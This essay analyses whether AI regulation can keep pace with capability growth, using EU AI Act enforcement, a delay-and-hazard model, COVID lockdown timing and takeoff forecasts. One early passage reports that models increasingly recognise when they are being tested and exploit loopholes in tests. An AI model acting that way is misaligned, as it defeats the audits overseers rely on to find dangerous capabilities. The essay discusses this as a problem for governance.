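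The AI Act already contains duties of this kind, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to find a model's weaknesses) and reporting serious incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, argued that the law can keep up, partly because its rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In October 2026 the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures. Its requests for this information did not imply that any company had broken the law, but they show that the Commission could question developers about the newest systems without new legislation.

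A legal duty can stay in force while the methods for meeting it go out of date. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often detect when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. An audit that was informative in 2024 might therefore miss a dangerous capability in 2026, even if the law requiring it had not changed.

### What European experts expect

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, asked 29 European AI experts some of these questions in mid-2024. They used a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that aims to bring out disagreements as well as consensus. Of the 203 people they invited, 22 answered the first round: eight academics, seven people from think tanks and other non-governmental organisations, five EU policymakers and two people from industry. Nineteen answered the second round, 12 of whom had also answered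 the first.

In the first round, 81% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, leaving regulatory gaps. The rest were neutral. Most respondents (86%) considered this outcome undesirable. Respondents were much less sure about the AI Act. About a third thought its risk-based approach would probably be future-proof, about a quarter thought it would not, and 43% were neutral.

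One respondent called the claim that regulation lags behind innovation "an old argument and not universally true". This person thought that the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, were neutral about technology, and that regulation sets out values that new technologies have to conform to. Bennett Moses would probably agree only in part. She argues that neutral drafting can treat existing technologies fairly but cannot by itself keep a law effective as technology changes, and that agencies, courts and law reform bodies have to help.

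The second round supports her. When the researchers asked what would keep the AI Act future-proof, 84% rated resources for enforcement as important, more than for any other factor. Updates to the rules came next at 78%, then a technology-neutral definition of AI at 61%. Several experts also complained that authorities had failed to enforce the GDPR and copyright law against ChatGPT. If they are right, the wording of those laws was not out of date, but the public benefited little from it because the laws were not enforced.

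The panel was so small that one person's answer moves a percentage by four or five points. Most members study or make AI policy, and only about one in nine of those invited answered the first round. The survey is useful evidence of what informed Europeans expected in 2024, but not a strong guide to how quickly laws age. Its emphasis on enforcement is consistent with later events. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement.

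### Which rules age fastest

How quickly a rule goes out of date depends mainly on how closely its wording is tied to a fact that developers can change. The table lists common kinds of rule in rough order, starting with those that go out of date fastest. The order is a judgement based on the cases above, since nobody seems to have measured it.

| Kind of rule | Example | What makes it go out of date | Likely speed |
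|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed technical or cost threshold | $10^{25}$ training operations | better methods, cheaper training, more computation at the time of use | two or three years |
| Required test or technical method | a particular test for dangerous capabilities | models pass the test, or recognise it | one to a few years |
| List of regulated uses | the AI Act's 2021 proposal | a new product that fits none of the uses, or all of them | sudden, and hard to predict |
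| Standard relative to the frontier | "high-impact capabilities" | the wording stays current, but older dangerous models drop out | slow for new models, fast for old ones |
| Duty to report incidents or undergo audits | reports of serious incidents | regulators lack the skill or staff to use the information | slow |
| Ban on a harmful result, or liability for it | the ban on abusive sexual images | it becomes harder to prove who or what caused the harm | very slow |

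Most laws combine several of these, and a duty that ages slowly can depend on a threshold that goes out of date quickly. The AI Act's incident-reporting duty, for example, should remain useful for many years, but it applies automatically only to models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by letting officials change the threshold without a new statute.

Lawmakers could also avoid numbers and lists altogether, but rules written in general terms may take longer to start working, because companies need to know what the law requires before they can obey it. One of the Delphi respondents called the AI Act's definitions "too broad and ambiguous". The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are written in general terms, which should help them stay current for longer, but this wording also left companies waiting for the late technical standards.

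## How much protection does a given delay cancel?

Even a rule that stays up to date protects nobody until it takes effect. The simplest way to judge whether it will come in time is to compare two speeds, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, do with this inequality:

$$\tau_{\text{capability}} < \tau_{\text{response}}$$

Here $\tau_{\text{capability}}$ is the typical time between important changes to the AI systems in use, and $\tau_{\text{response}}$ is the time people need to assess those changes and put an adequate response in place. If companies make such changes every four months and regulators need a year to respond, the inequality holds, and two more changes will have occurred by the time the response to the first is ready.

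Sienicki and Sienicki caution that the inequality does not prove that safeguards fail. Existing restrictions may already cover the new system, or its developer may hold it back until a response is ready. The size and nature of the changes matter as well as their frequency. They also point out that there is no agreed scale for measuring what AI systems can do or what people can control. A widening gap between the two may still leave a safe margin, and a constant gap may have been unsafe from the start.

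The inequality also includes no hazard and no date after which a response stops helping, so we can't use it to calculate whether a year's delay loses 5% of the protection or all of it. That requires a model with a hazard and a danger window.

### A small model of delay

The following model is an illustration, not a forecast. Nobody has measured the hazard from advanced AI well enough to supply real numbers.

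Let $h(t)$ be the hazard at time $t$ after the first usable warning. The danger window runs from 0 to $T$. A response has no effect before time $L$, then removes a fixed share $s$ of the hazard until $T$.

Adding up the hazard over a period gives the accumulated hazard:

$$H(a,b) = \int_a^b h(t)\,dt$$

When this number is small, it is almost the same as the probability of a catastrophe during the period.

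Without a response, the total risk is therefore about $H(0,T)$. With one, it is the full hazard up to $L$ plus the reduced hazard afterwards, or $H(0,L) + (1-s)H(L,T)$. Subtracting the second from the first gives the protective value, $s \times H(L,T)$. A response at the first warning would have been worth $s \times H(0,T)$. Dividing one by the other gives the retained share, $R$, and $s$ cancels:

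$$R = \frac{H(L,T)}{H(0,T)}$$

A delayed rule retains a share of its protection equal to the fraction of the danger that still lies ahead when it takes effect. The same delay therefore removes the same share of protection from a weak rule as from a strong one, though the strong rule loses more in absolute terms.

If the hazard is constant, $H(L,T)$ is $h \times (T-L)$ and $H(0,T)$ is $h \times T$, so

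$$R = 1 - \frac{L}{T}$$

A two-year delay in a six-year window then loses a third of the protection.

Now suppose the hazard doubles every $D$, so that $h(t) = h_0 2^{t/D}$. Its accumulated value between two dates is

$$H(a,b) = \frac{h_0 D}{\ln 2}\left(2^{b/D} - 2^{a/D}\right)$$

The factor in front appears in both halves of the ratio and cancels. If the window contains $n$ doublings, then $T = nD$ and

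$$R = \frac{2^n - 2^{L/D}}{2^n - 1}$$

as long as $L$ is shorter than $T$. Once $L$ reaches $T$, $R$ is zero.

Over a window of six doublings, the hazard grows 64-fold. If it doubles every 12 months, the window lasts 72 months and a 24-month delay covers two of the doublings. The retained share is $(64-4)/63$, or 95%. The table gives the same calculation for other delays and doubling times, with the result for a constant hazard over the same window in brackets.

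| Delay, L | Doubling every 12 months (T = 72 months) | Doubling every 7 months (T = 42 months) | Doubling every 4 months (T = 24 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 99% (92%) | 99% (86%) | 97% (75%) |
| 12 months | 98% (83%) | 96% (71%) | 89% (50%) |
| 18 months | 97% (75%) | 92% (57%) | 66% (25%) |
| 24 months | 95% (67%) | 84% (43%) | 0% (0%) |
| 36 months | 89% (50%) | 46% (14%) | 0% (0%) |
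| 40 months | 86% (44%) | 18% (5%) | 0% (0%) |

The EU AI Act took 40 months to go from proposal to entry into force. Its stand-alone high-risk duties apply about 80 months after the proposal, so they would miss all three windows if the first warning had come on the day of the proposal.

If a danger doubles every four months, a response that takes a year arrives after three doublings but still keeps 89% of its value. A response that takes three months arrives before the danger has doubled once, but it is worthless if the window for acting closes after two months.

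### Why the early months cost so little

A given delay cancels less protection when a danger is growing than when it is constant, because most of a growing danger comes late. If the six-doubling window is split into six equal periods, the hazard that accumulates in them is in the proportions 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, which add up to 63. The last period contains slightly more than half of the total. The first three contain 7 parts, so a response that comes halfway through the window has missed only 11% of the danger.

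In a window with many doublings, one can therefore estimate $R$ quickly by counting the doubling times that remain when the response takes effect. Delay matters only because it reduces that number. With one doubling time remaining, the response keeps about half its value. With two it keeps about three quarters, and with three about seven eighths.

The protection lost to each further month of delay rises steeply. If the hazard doubles every four months in a 24-month window, the first month of delay loses 0.3% of the protective value, the thirteenth loses 2.4%, and the twenty-fourth loses 16%. A second year of delay therefore loses far more than the first, even if legislators saw no obvious loss in the first year.

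A delay can also do harm when the response retains most of its protection. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and doubles every year for six years. Without a response, the total risk is about 9%. A two-year delay to a perfect response would add about 0.43 percentage points of risk, which is only 5% of the total. If the hazard instead stayed at 0.1% a year, the total would be 0.6%, and the same delay would add 0.2 points. The delay therefore adds about twice as much risk when the hazard grows, even though it cancels a much smaller share of the protection (5% rather than a third).

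Because of this timing, a measure that applies only for the first 12 months of the 24-month window provides 11% of the protection of one that applies throughout, while the same measure in the last 12 months provides 89%. A temporary measure early in the window is therefore worth having mainly if people use the time to prepare something that lasts, or if the measure slows the growth of the danger.

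Some dangers shrink over time instead. When a researcher publishes a serious software flaw, the risk may be greatest in the first days, before most users have installed a fix. If the hazard halved every four months over the same 24-month window, a 12-month delay would leave only 11% of the protection instead of 89%. Other dangers may be close to zero until a capability crosses some threshold. A response in force before then keeps practically all its value, however long it took.

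### How long is the window?

Each column of the first table contains six doublings, so faster growth also closes the window sooner. That assumption is reasonable if the window closes when AI reaches a capability level beyond which people can no longer correct a mistake. But the window might close on a date that depends little on how fast AI improves, such as when hospitals and power companies finish replacing vulnerable software.

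With a fixed window, a delayed response keeps a larger share of its value when the hazard grows faster. Suppose the window is 42 months long and the response takes 24. The response keeps 71% of its value if the hazard doubles every 12 months, 84% if it doubles every seven, and 96% if it doubles every four. Faster growth produces the zeros in the last column of the table only by shortening the window.

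The answer depends heavily on how many doublings the window contains, which nobody knows. The next table keeps the delay at 24 months and varies only the number of doublings.

| Doublings in the window, n | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 80% | 35% | 0% |
| 5 | 90% | 68% | 0% |
| 6 | 95% | 84% | 0% |
| 7 | 98% | 92% | 50% |
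| 8 | 99% | 96% | 75% |

At the fastest rate, going from six doublings to seven adds four months to the window and raises the retained share from zero to half. A forecast of when AI will reach some critical level can easily be wrong by more than four months, so the zero does not prove that a two-year law is useless, and the 95% does not justify taking two years.

The calculation still works when the length of the window is uncertain. Suppose the hazard doubles every four months, the response takes 24 months, and the window is equally likely to last 20, 24, 28 or 32 months. The response gives no protection if the window lasts 20 or 24 months. On a simple average of the four cases, it retains 31% of the protection an immediate response would give, but this understates its value because the longer windows contain far more danger. Dividing the delayed response's average protection by the immediate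 response's gives 54%. This assumes that the hazard keeps doubling until the window closes, which becomes less plausible the longer the window lasts.

The doubling time in the formula is that of the hazard, not of METR's time horizon. If the hazard doubles more slowly than the time horizon, using the time horizon's doubling time would understate the protection lost to a delay. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months and the hazard every eight. If the window still closes after six doublings of the time horizon, or 24 months, the hazard doubles only three times, and a 12-month delay leaves 74% of the protection instead of 89%.

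### Large risks and weaker responses

The simple ratio works because a small accumulated hazard is nearly equal to a probability. Probabilities can't exceed 100%, though, so the shortcut fails when the total risk is large. The exact chance of getting through the window without a catastrophe is $e^{-H(0,T)}$ with no response. A response from time $L$ raises it to $e^{-H(0,T)+sH(L,T)}$. Taking the difference, and dividing by what an immediate response would have achieved, gives

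$$R = \frac{e^{sH(L,T)} - 1}{e^{sH(0,T)} - 1}$$

If a delay ends inside the window, the response always keeps less of its value than the simple ratio gives. Consider a constant hazard that adds up to a 90% risk over the window, and a response that removes all of it. At the first warning, the response would raise the chance of survival from 10% to 100%. Halfway through the window, the chance that the catastrophe has not already happened is 32%, so the response can raise the chance of survival from 10% to at most 32%. It keeps 24% of its value, whereas the simple ratio gives 50%.

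The correction is smaller for a growing hazard, because less of the danger comes before the response. If the response comes after three of six doublings and the total risk is 90%, $R$ is 75% instead of the 89% given by the simple formula. With a total risk of 10%, it is still about 88%. $R$ also now depends on the strength of the response. If the response removed only half of the hazard in the 90% case, $R$ would be 82%. The simple formula is safe to use for someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely, but someone who thinks it is probable needs the exact one, which shows that delay cancels more of the protection.

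It is harder to correct the assumption that the response removes the same share of the hazard whenever it starts. A later rule may have to allow more exceptions because the technology has become entrenched. Suppose a rule would have removed 60% of the hazard at the first warning but removes only 40% a year later. In the window with four-month doublings, the small-risk formula gives 89% of the protection remaining after accounting for the delay alone. Multiplying by 40/60 lowers this to 59%.

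Waiting can also improve a rule, since lawmakers may learn what to forbid. If an immediate rule would remove 20% of the hazard and a later one would remove 60%, the later rule provides about 2.7 times as much protection, even after accounting for the delay.

When the inequality from Sienicki and Sienicki holds, meaning that important changes come more often than regulatory responses, each response is likely to address systems that companies have already replaced. The model's fixed share is then probably too high, unless the rule is one of those that age slowly.

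### Harms that spread

In the model, a catastrophe is a single event that either happens or doesn't. But many harms grow out of earlier harm. An infected person infects others, and a malicious program that copies itself makes copies that also copy themselves.

If such a harm doubles every $D$ until a response stops its growth, its size at that moment is proportional to $2^{L/D}$. More cases follow while the outbreak dies down, but if daily cases shrink at the same rate whenever the response begins, the number of later cases is also proportional to $2^{L/D}$. Each doubling time of delay therefore doubles the whole outbreak. Acting earlier by a time $\Delta$ avoids this share of the harm:

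$$1 - 2^{-\Delta/D}$$

The arithmetic is nearly the same as in the earlier result, although this one sounds much harsher. In the six-doubling window, 1/63 of the hazard accumulates before the response if it comes after one doubling, then 3/63 after two, 7/63 after three, and so on through 15/63, 31/63 and 63/63. Each extra doubling of delay therefore roughly doubles the loss there too. The loss looks small at first because $R$ compares it with the danger over the whole window. A government that stops an outbreak after three of six doublings has prevented 89% of the growth it could have prevented, but it still has eight times as many cases as if it had acted at once.

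In the model of a single catastrophe, delay does no further damage once the response comes, because a late response removes the same share of the remaining hazard as an early one would have. But when a harm spreads, delay makes everything after the response larger, including the effort needed to control the outbreak.

### A test on COVID-19

The first wave of COVID-19 is a good test of the formula for spreading harms, because infections doubled within days and several research teams have estimated what would have happened if governments had acted earlier. One witness's evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) put the doubling time in mid-March 2020 at 3.7 to 4.2 days. The formula implies that, at that rate, acting a week earlier would have avoided 68% to 73% of the harm, and two weeks earlier 90% to 93%.

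Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, got almost exactly these results for England. They fitted three growth rates to confirmed cases from hospitals and public health laboratories. Cases grew by about 21% a day at first and by 6% a day after the voluntary measures of mid-March, then fell by 4% a day after lockdown. When the researchers simulated both changes in growth rate happening one week earlier, total cases by 1 June fell by 74%, from about 158,000 to 41,000. Moving the changes two weeks earlier cut total cases by 93%.

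The match isn't independent evidence, however, because the simulation already contains the formula. Growth of 21% a day gives a doubling time of 3.6 days, and bringing the measures forward by a week removes seven days of growth at that rate. The simulation's more useful finding is that England could have reached the same low level of daily cases after 35 days of lockdown instead of 69 if the government had acted a week earlier.

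The best-known British estimate is lower. In November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* cited an estimate that locking down a week sooner would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by about 23,000, or 48%. The estimate comes from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock et al.), which modelled the spread of the virus in care homes, hospitals and the wider community. Its central estimate was 25,600 deaths instead of 48,600, with a 95% range of 15,900 to 38,400. Even 15,900 deaths would be a reduction of only about 67%, just below what the formula gives.

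Knock et al. also estimated that locking down a week later would have led to 132,800 deaths, 2.7 times as many. If growth were steadily exponential, locking down a week earlier would have divided deaths by the same factor, but in their estimates it divides them by only 1.9. Some deaths may not have depended much on the date of lockdown, perhaps because lockdown did less to stop the virus spreading inside care homes. If about 17,000 deaths did not depend on the date and the other 32,000 followed the formula, a doubling time of 3.7 days would reproduce all three estimates. This is only a suggestion, because with three quantities to choose and three numbers to fit, some such split was bound to exist. The doubling time does fall within the witness's range, which gives the explanation some support.

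The Inquiry stated its figure too confidently. In February 2026, the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees the use of official statistics in Britain, objected to the executive summary's claim that modelling had "established" the reduction. It also pointed out that the model had brought forward both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the lockdown of 23 March, whereas the summary attributed the whole effect to the lockdown. The Inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definite but stood by the conclusion that lockdown should have come a week earlier (Connah, in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*). The second objection also matters for the formula, because the 48% measures the value of bringing forward a whole sequence of measures, not just the lockdown order.

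In *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) simulated the same sequence of control measures starting one and two weeks earlier. The results are published in *COVID-19 Projections*, from Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health. Starting on 8 March instead of 15 March would have avoided 53% of confirmed cases and 49% of deaths up to 3 May. Starting on 1 March would have avoided 91% of both. In the New York area, starting one week earlier would have avoided 73% of cases and 78% of deaths, and starting two weeks earlier would have avoided 97% of both.

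No single doubling time fits the national figures. If acting one week earlier leaves 47% of cases, acting two weeks earlier should leave 47% of 47%, or 22%, but only 9% remained in the simulation. The results imply cases doubled about every 2.9 days in the first week of March and every 6.4 days in the second, possibly because people were already cutting their contacts before the official measures. *The Effect of Large-Scale Anti-Contagion Policies on the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Hsiang et al., 2020) estimated that without any policy early infections grew by about 38% a day, doubling roughly every two days. At that rate, acting one week earlier would avoid about 90% of the harm.

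Smaller changes in timing had similar effects in models of Germany and China. In *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19*, Dehning and colleagues estimated early spreading and recovery rates for Germany that imply a doubling time of about 2.4 days. According to a review of such models, *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, moving restrictions five days earlier or later in their simulations changed total cases at least threefold. The formula gives about fourfold. The review also describes a study of China by Yang and colleagues, in which acting five days early led to 40,991 cases by the end of April, compared with 351,874 for acting five days late.

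The last column of the table shows the doubling time that would make the formula match each central estimate.

| Study | Place | Change in timing | Estimated effect | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and colleagues | England | 1 week earlier | 74% fewer cases | 3.6 days |
| Arnold and colleagues | England | 2 weeks earlier | 93% fewer cases | 3.6 days |
| Knock et al. | England | 1 week earlier | about 48% fewer deaths | about 7½ days |
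| Knock et al. | England | 1 week later | 2.7 times as many deaths | 4.8 days |
| Pei and colleagues | United States | 1 week earlier | 53% fewer cases | 6.4 days |
| Pei and colleagues | United States | 2 weeks earlier | 91% fewer cases | 4.0 days |
| Pei and colleagues | New York area | 1 week earlier | 73% fewer cases | 3.7 days |
| Yang and colleagues | China | 10 days' difference | 8.6 times as many cases | 3.2 days |
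| Dehning and colleagues | Germany | 5 days' difference | at least 3 times as many cases | 3.2 days or less |

The formula gets the direction and rough size of the effect right, but it can overstate the benefit of a single week by 20 percentage points or more when growth is already slowing or when the measure doesn't affect part of the harm. Both could easily happen with AI. Companies may become more careful before a law requires it, as OpenAI did when it paused training in August, and a rule for one country's developers may not reduce danger from other sources.

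These studies also assume that governments could have moved everything forward without losing anything else. Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health warns that in practice uncertainty, economic worries, logistics and slow decisions get in the way, and that the public may be slower to comply when the risk is less obvious. Shortening $L$ by a week makes a large difference in the simulations, but they don't show which part of the lag could have been a week shorter.

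Pei and colleagues also simulated what would happen if America relaxed its restrictions in May 2020 and then had to restore them. Confirmed cases would keep falling at first because of the earlier restrictions and the time between infection and diagnosis, giving a "false signal" that the outbreak was under control. Restoring the restrictions after three weeks instead of two would lead to about 23,000 more deaths by 1 July. A danger from AI could be similarly hard to see if stolen credentials or hidden flaws caused damage only weeks later.

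An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) calls the British estimate "simply not credible", citing a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced COVID deaths by just over 3% on average. It also cites a study in the journal *Health Economics* which found that countries that locked down earlier did not have lower excess deaths. Comparisons between countries can mislead because governments had more reason to lock down early if their outbreaks were already severe. Simulations can mislead too. Arnold and colleagues, for example, attribute the whole fall in growth to official measures, although some people would have stayed at home anyway.

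This dispute is mainly about how well lockdowns worked ($s$ in the model) and only partly about timing. If a lockdown barely slows an epidemic, imposing it a week earlier saves few lives. Similarly, an AI law that does almost nothing can still have an $R$ of 95%.

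## How does the answer differ between a slow and a fast takeoff?

In the model so far, the hazard doubles at regular intervals. In a fast takeoff, each doubling might take less time than the last because AI systems could help build their successors. A two-year law that keeps most of its value when the doubling time is constant can lose all of it when the doubling time shrinks.

### Three definitions of takeoff speed

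The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, summarises his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). Legislatures pass laws within days only in rare emergencies, and almost any legislature could pass one within a century, so whether regulation can keep up is mostly a question about moderate takeoffs. The simpler division into fast (months or less) and slow (years or more) splits the moderate category in two.

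Bostrom's scheme doesn't specify when a takeoff begins or ends. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test that economists could apply. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy grows now, so even a slow takeoff would be an economic upheaval.

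The essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out a weakness in this test. Suppose AI accounts for 1% of world output and quadruples every year while everything else stays the same. Starting from 100, world output would rise to 103, 115, 163 and then 355. It would more than double in the fourth year with no complete four-year doubling beforehand, so the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test, even though AI had grown at a constant rate. Someone watching only total output would have seen 3% growth in the first year.

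Tom Davidson, a researcher who models AI progress, avoided this problem by measuring what AI can do. In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, he defined takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate 100%, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. Under this definition, takeoff can start before any company replaces a worker. If businesses adopted AI slowly, takeoff as Davidson defines it could be over within a year, while takeoff as Christiano defines it had hardly begun.

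Thomas Larsen, who writes on AI safety, thinks people should rely less on the concepts of "fast" and "slow" takeoff because they are so unclear. The length of the danger window is what matters for judging a law. Neither Davidson's definition nor Christiano's measures danger, but Davidson's is closer to capturing the window's length because a model can be dangerous before it is profitable.

### How AI could speed up AI research

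The main reason to expect a fast takeoff is that AI can help with AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which better algorithms make models more capable for the same amount of computation, and more capable models help researchers find still better algorithms. The paper measures algorithms by their efficiency, which doubles when a developer needs half as much computation to reach the same capability. By one measure, efficiency rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, doubling roughly every nine months.

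A feedback loop doesn't necessarily make growth accelerate. Suppose efficiency stands at 100 and researchers add 10 a month, so it is growing by 10% a month. When it reaches 200, they have to add 20 a month to keep it growing at 10%. If better AI lets them add 25, growth rises to 12.5% and the next doubling takes 20% less time. If they add only 16 because they have used up the easy ideas, growth falls to 8% and the next doubling takes 25% longer, even though they are adding more each month than they did at the start.

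Economists describe this with an elasticity, written ε here, which is the percentage rise in monthly improvements that results from a 1% rise in efficiency. If ε stays constant and other inputs are fixed, each doubling takes a fraction r of the time of the last:

$$r = 2^{1-\varepsilon}$$

Each doubling takes less time than the last if ε is above 1, more time if it is below 1, and the same time if it is exactly 1. In the example, ε is about 1.32 when researchers add 25 a month and 0.68 when they add 16.

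In most industries ε is well below 1, and growth continues only because companies keep adding researchers and equipment. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading AI developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the number of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. The steady doublings of recent years are therefore compatible with a weak feedback loop.

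The loop through AI's own capabilities adds a second term to ε:

$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\text{direct}} + \varepsilon_{\text{capability from algorithms}} \times \varepsilon_{\text{discovery from capability}}$$

The first term is the effect of existing algorithms on further discovery when AI gives no help. The second multiplies the two links in the loop, so a weakness in either link weakens the whole loop. If the first term were 0.4, the loop would have to contribute more than 0.6 for growth to accelerate without extra people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration. They prefer this to "recursive self-improvement", which some writers apply to any feedback and others only to AI that improves itself without human help.

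Automating all AI research would not be enough to produce a self-sustaining acceleration. In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, each improvement could still be harder to find than the last, even in a fully automated laboratory, and progress would then slow down unless the laboratory got more chips. The British mathematician I. J. Good had argued otherwise in 1965, writing that if a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

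### Is the loop strong enough?

Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated in September 2026 that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Based on how much AI engineers said the tools helped them, the figure had been around 9% since coding agents came out. With the index rising about 14 points a year, a gain of 9% per point would roughly triple research productivity in a year, and a gain of 15% would multiply it by seven.

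On these figures, the loop had about three fifths of the strength needed for a self-sustaining acceleration. The paper did not rule out such an acceleration in the near future, because engineers may misjudge how much AI helps them and the paper found ample evidence that the return was rising. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the researchers called the calibration "very loose".

The estimate also describes the current loop, which several bottlenecks could weaken. One is computation for experiments, because even if an AI system proposed a thousand ideas a day, someone would still have to test them on chips. According to an estimate the paper cites, OpenAI spent 10% of its research computation in 2024 on final training runs and 90% on experiments and other work that didn't go directly into a released model. Shortages of data or human judgement could have a similar effect.

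AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the process. Suppose training has two equally expensive steps and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that step free, the total cost would fall by only half, which is one doubling of efficiency. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and someone looking at a few months of data could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

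The acceleration might also sustain itself but stay narrow. The loop requires AI to be good at improving algorithms, not at running a hospital or negotiating a contract. Progress might therefore become very fast in coding, mathematics and other work with checkable answers while the wider economy changes slowly. That would be less reassuring for safety than for employment, because AI could also improve quickly at breaking into computers, where a program can check whether an attempt has worked.

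The METR note says that the evidence isn't overwhelming for any of these limits and that "an extended and rapid acceleration" can't be ruled out. METR's later study of Anthropic found progress at about twice its old pace and no clear bottleneck for the next 12 months. This doesn't contradict the September estimate, because a loop with ε below 1 can still speed up research, though each gain leads to a smaller one.

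It may be hard to tell from the outside when the self-improvement loop becomes strong enough to start a takeoff. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop with a reproduction number, as in the study of epidemics. The effects of a small improvement grow from one generation of AI systems to the next when the number is above 1 and fade when it is below 1. In this model, the number can pass 1 before progress visibly accelerates, and progress can be very fast while the number is still below 1. Regulators who wait for visible acceleration could therefore miss the beginning of a takeoff or react to a false one.

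### What happens when each doubling is shorter than the last

Let the first doubling of the hazard take D, and let each later one take a fraction r of the time of the one before. The first k doublings then take

$$D \times \frac{1-r^k}{1-r}$$

If r is below 1, this total cannot exceed $D/(1-r)$, however many doublings there are. With D at four months and r at 0.8, the first six doublings take 4, 3.2, 2.6, 2.0, 1.6 and 1.3 months, or just under 15 months in total. Infinitely many would take 20 months. Real growth would hit some physical limit first, but the formula shows how quickly the doublings could come before then.

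The hazard during each doubling is on average twice what it was during the one before, but it lasts only r times as long. The accumulated hazard therefore grows by a factor of 2r per doubling instead of 2. If the window contains n doublings, and k of them have happened by the time the response takes effect, the retained share is

$$R = \frac{(2r)^n - (2r)^k}{(2r)^n - 1}$$

as long as 2r is not exactly 1. After a 12-month delay with r at 0.8, about 4.1 doublings have happened. Since $1.6^6$ is about 16.8 and $1.6^{4.1}$ is about 6.9, the response keeps 9.9/15.8, or 63%, of its value. With steady four-month doublings it would keep 89%.

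Each row of the table has six doublings in the window.

| Case | Length of doublings | Window | R after 3 months | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 12 months each | 72 months | over 99% | 98% | 95% | 76% |
| Slowing | 4 months, then each 25% longer | 45 months | over 99% | 96% | 83% | 0% |
| Steady | 4 months each | 24 months | 99% | 89% | 0% | 0% |
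| Accelerating | 4 months, then each 20% shorter | 15 months | 97% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| One sudden speed-up | 2 months each | 12 months | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Strongly accelerating | 4 months, then each 40% shorter | 9.5 months | 93% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A response that takes three months keeps more than nine tenths of its value in every row, while one that takes four years has value only in the slow case. The fastest laws that put duties on AI companies have lags of between one and two years, and the value of a response in that range depends almost entirely on which row turns out to be right.

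The 63% figure is sensitive to further delay. When the response arrives after 12 months in the accelerating case, fewer than three months of the window remain. Two more months of delay would cut the retained share to 26%, and three would cut it to zero. The hazard is so high by the end that even a few weeks of protection matter a lot, but a law that takes full effect in those weeks has to work immediately, with no time for companies to learn how to comply or for regulators to correct mistakes.

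Acceleration also makes the number of doublings in the window matter less. If the critical level of capability is ten doublings away instead of six, the window is 16 months longer under steady growth but only about three months longer under accelerating growth. With a seventh doubling, a two-year law would keep half its value under steady growth, but under accelerating growth the window closes within 20 months wherever the critical level lies.

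Nobody could easily tell a slow takeoff from a fast one in time. After 12 months, an accelerating hazard would be only about 2.2 times as high as a steady one. If time horizons followed the same two paths, the difference would be far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. By the time the chart clearly showed acceleration, little time would be left to act.

### Who expects a fast takeoff

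The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, moved its predictions much earlier after METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its automated researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028.

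Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had put a 50% chance on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to thezvi. The group's simplest methods extend recent trends as a line or a curve, and most of these give dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. One of them assumes no further acceleration from automation and still gives a date in the second half of 2027, so the forecast of an early arrival doesn't depend on doubling times getting shorter.

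The group's more elaborate model gives February 2027, but that date comes from a small fraction of its simulations. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was already progressing 1.7 times as fast as it had historically. Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They kept the few simulated futures in which it had happened and looked at what came next. That method is sound if the model was right and the world took an unlikely path. If the model was wrong, those few futures may be a poor guide, and the group says it has not worked out why the model failed. Most of the simple methods share a weakness too, since they rely on data from Anthropic.

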